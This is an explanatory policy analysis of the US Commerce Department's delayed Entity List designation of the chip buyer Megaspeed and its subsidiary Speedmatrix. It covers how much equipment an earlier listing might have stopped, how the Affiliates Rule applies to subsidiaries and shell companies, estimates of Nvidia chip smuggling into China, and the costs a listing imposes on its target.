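The low figures below include only purchases in published records. The high figures are based on the assumption that Speedmatrix kept buying at its average rate until the actual listing. It bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment in the 21 months to February 2026, or about $229 million a month.

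| Date of listing | Months earlier | Low figure | High figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2025 | 13½ | $0.8 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 23 May 2026 | 6 | None | $1.4 billion |
| 23 September 2026 | 2 | None | $0.5 billion |

The low figures are probably much nearer the truth. Megaspeed could have reached the high ones only by buying at its old rate for nine months after its recorded purchases end, while Nvidia refused to supply it and prosecutors investigated it. The one reason to think it wanted more machines is that in August 2025 it recorded a proposed $781 million deal for the Computility site, which was to open during 2026. But it may have meant to fill that site with hardware already in storage. For the six months after May 2026, a few hundred million dollars seems a generous guess, and zero is quite possible.

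All these figures hold only if suppliers would have obeyed the listing and the goods had not already left. In its September 2025 rule, BIS gave shipments in transit about a month to arrive. Under similar terms, a listing in early November 2025 might have let the GB300 racks through, and one in December would have been too late to stop them.

Nearly all of the documented harm from the delay depends on whether Commerce could have acted by about October 2025. That would have been fast, since other officials reportedly began pressing it only that autumn, but it was possible because Commerce had inspected Megaspeed in June and had been investigating it since 2024. The complaint that Commerce should have acted by then is separate from the complaint about Lutnick's reported refusals in 2026, though his critics tend to conflate them.

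The 17,544 GB300 chips in the November shipment have roughly the computing power of 44,000 H100s. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, implies that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The shipment would add about 2 per cent to that, a small increase for the country but a lot of computing power for one company.

### If Commerce had listed only the parent company

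An earlier listing would also have had to name the right companies. Suppose Commerce lists only a holding company, Alpha, which owns exactly 50 per cent of Beta. Alpha's owner also owns Gamma. A month later, a friend of the owner registers a shell company, Delta.

| Company buying the chips | Affiliates Rule in force | Affiliates Rule suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Beta, the 50 per cent subsidiary | Covered | Not covered |
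| Gamma, the sister company | Not covered | Not covered |
| Delta, the new shell | Not covered | Not covered |

Beta is covered because the rule applies to ownership of 50 per cent or more. If Alpha sold one per cent of Beta to an unlisted buyer, Beta would no longer be covered. Gamma isn't covered because Alpha owns none of it, and the rule doesn't extend to companies that merely share an unlisted owner. Commerce could cover Gamma by listing a holding company above both Alpha and Gamma, provided the rule was in force. Delta isn't covered even if the friend does whatever Alpha's owner tells him.

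A seller who knows that one of these companies is buying on Alpha's behalf always needs a licence, because Alpha is then a party to the deal, but this can be hard for the seller to find out. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, described Megaspeed's own ownership as a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. A supplier in California would have trouble working out whether Megaspeed owned 49 or 51 per cent of a given company.

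If Commerce had listed only Megaspeed's Singapore company on 8 October 2025, the Affiliates Rule would have covered Speedmatrix as a subsidiary, but only until the rule was suspended on 10 November. After that, the listing would not have required Aivres to get a licence to ship the GB300 racks. To keep the requirement in place, Commerce would have had to list Speedmatrix by name, as it eventually did.

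Even the longer list of November 2026 may have missed relevant companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*, reported that The New York Times had traced nearly 400 Nvidia servers to firms tied to Alice Huang. If she owned those firms separately from Megaspeed, they are in the same position as Gamma.

### Chips already installed, and the rush to rent

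By early October 2025, Megaspeed had already imported at least 118,000 of the roughly 136,000 Nvidia chips recorded in customs data through the end of November. A listing could not have recovered those chips, but it could have held up the spare parts that Nvidia says Commerce has let it send Megaspeed since June 2025. Some servers might then have gradually gone out of service.

A listing also couldn't have stopped Alibaba from using Megaspeed's servers over the internet, because BIS didn't restrict such rentals until 19 November 2026. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce authority over cloud access to restricted technology, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had still not acted by mid-November.

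Chinese companies expected a restriction. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report of 12 November, cited three people familiar with the matter who said a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed securing Nvidia capacity abroad. They added that some companies had contacted data centre operators to reserve it, and smaller AI developers were considering the same. Two of them also said that traders inside China had begun stockpiling smuggled chips.

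The companies behind this rush feared new limits on renting, which a Megaspeed listing would not have imposed. Commerce's delay gave buyers time to prepare, but listing Megaspeed in May might have set off the same rush six months before the remote access rule was ready.

The companies that hurried to rent probably gained little, since large existing rentals will also need a licence by February 2027. The stockpiled chips are a more lasting problem because American rules are hard to enforce on hardware in a Shanghai warehouse. Reuters gave no quantities for the rentals or the chips, so the size of the rush is unknown.

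### How much smuggling goes on

Researchers have estimated how many chips smugglers move to China, but not how many more they would move without the Entity List. The estimates are still useful because they show what kind of trade the list has to curb.

Epoch AI estimated the total number of diverted chips in two ways. The first began with the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had been diverted or gone missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, guessing that about a quarter of diversion comes to light, and got a median of about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each one handles, and gave about 700,000. Combining the two, Epoch AI put the total at 660,000, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

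Two earlier estimates are broadly similar. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the 2024 figure at about 140,000 chips, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because ChinaTalk's analyst started from the think tank's figure and Epoch AI borrowed parts of its model.

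Megaspeed accounts for about 111,000 H100-equivalents, almost 40 per cent of the alleged diversion in Epoch AI's database. That figure is based on the 50,000 chips Megaspeed imported beyond the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia's inspectors had catalogued. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips were diverted. Citing the estimate as evidence against Megaspeed would therefore be circular.

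The gap may also be smaller than 50,000. Nvidia told Bloomberg in December 2025 that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware, though it didn't say how many chips were there. But Nvidia had also told Washington that it visited eight data centre operators, and two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. If the chips did go to China, they had probably left Megaspeed's possession before 2026, so a listing in May 2026 would have come too late to stop the transfer.

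Epoch AI estimates that smuggled computing power tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, even though BIS was still adding companies to the Entity List for most of 2025. This increase doesn't show that listings fail, because smugglers also had faster chips to sell. In addition, Commerce restricted the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for China, in April 2025, which sent more buyers to the black market.

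### Middlemen and staff

C4ADS looked at much smaller deals. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total and averaged about $268,000, not much more than Speedmatrix paid for a single H100 server. C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in the records, so the real trade is certainly larger.

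The Entity List works poorly against dealers of this size because they can register a new company faster than officials can list the old one.

Middlemen also help buyers who are already on the list. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes obtained at least 56 restricted chips through companies without credentials between July 2025 and January 2026. In October 2026, a university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200 chips despite being on the American blacklist, according to procurement records that AsiaOne described. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) suggests that other blacklisted universities did the same.

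Some smugglers buy inside the United States. The Wire China described the case of Hao Global, whose operator agreed to buy more than 7,000 Nvidia chips from Lenovo for around $160 million. Lenovo said he had falsified his identity, paperwork and assurances that he would comply with the rules, and nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo took part in the scheme. The Entity List could not have helped, because BIS can't use it against an American company. Prosecutors instead obtained a guilty plea.

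Catching this kind of fraud requires inspectors to check customers and visit warehouses. Kessler had told Congress that his enforcement unit was overburdened, and the best-known count of Megaspeed's chips came from Nvidia, which designed them. If BIS can spare only a few inspectors for South-East Asia, sending them to Johor may do more good than adding another company to the Entity List.

### The Inspur comparison

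Commerce added Inspur Group to the Entity List in March 2023 but did not add six of its subsidiaries until March 2025. In the meantime, Megaspeed was becoming a large customer of the Inspur-linked Aivres, with about $2.5 billion of orders in its records.

Inspur's listing made it harder to send American goods to Inspur, but it did not stop Aivres from buying Nvidia chips in the United States or exporting them to an unlisted company in Malaysia. The Entity List was never designed to prevent such transactions. Listing Inspur's subsidiaries sooner would not have stopped them, and BIS couldn't list Aivres itself.

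Commerce did better with Megaspeed in one respect, because it named several subsidiaries on the first day. Even if officials needed time to identify them, a year seems far too long, because Speedmatrix was in the customs data and The New York Times had written about the Malaysian subsidiary a year earlier.

### What a listing still costs its target

Listings can still be useful, because smugglers charge extra for their trouble. PC Gamer, citing a Financial Times investigation, reported that Chinese dealers sold racks of Nvidia chips in 2025 for about $489,000, a premium of around 50 per cent. At that price, a buyer with a fixed budget gets a third fewer chips. The premium comes from the export controls as a whole, though, and no one has worked out how much of it is due to the Entity List.

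A listing probably hurts a company like Megaspeed most through its banks and landlords. Megaspeed's $897 million lease with YTL DC South required a $300 million bank guarantee, according to The Straits Times. Few banks would want to guarantee the rent of a company that can no longer buy American servers, even though a listing doesn't forbid them to. If Commerce had listed Megaspeed in 2025, the company might have struggled to finance its expansion even where suppliers were willing to risk dealing with it.

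Bad publicity can have some of the same effect as a listing. Stanciuc reported on 10 November 2026, almost two weeks before the listing, that Megaspeed's largest landlord had already dropped it.

Restricting chips may also become less useful over time. Experts quoted in *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026), an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, said the tighter American rules were reducing China's access to chips in the short term while giving Beijing more reason to develop its own. If they are right, keeping 18,000 Blackwell chips from Alibaba would have been more useful in 2025 than it will be once Chinese factories can make a good substitute.
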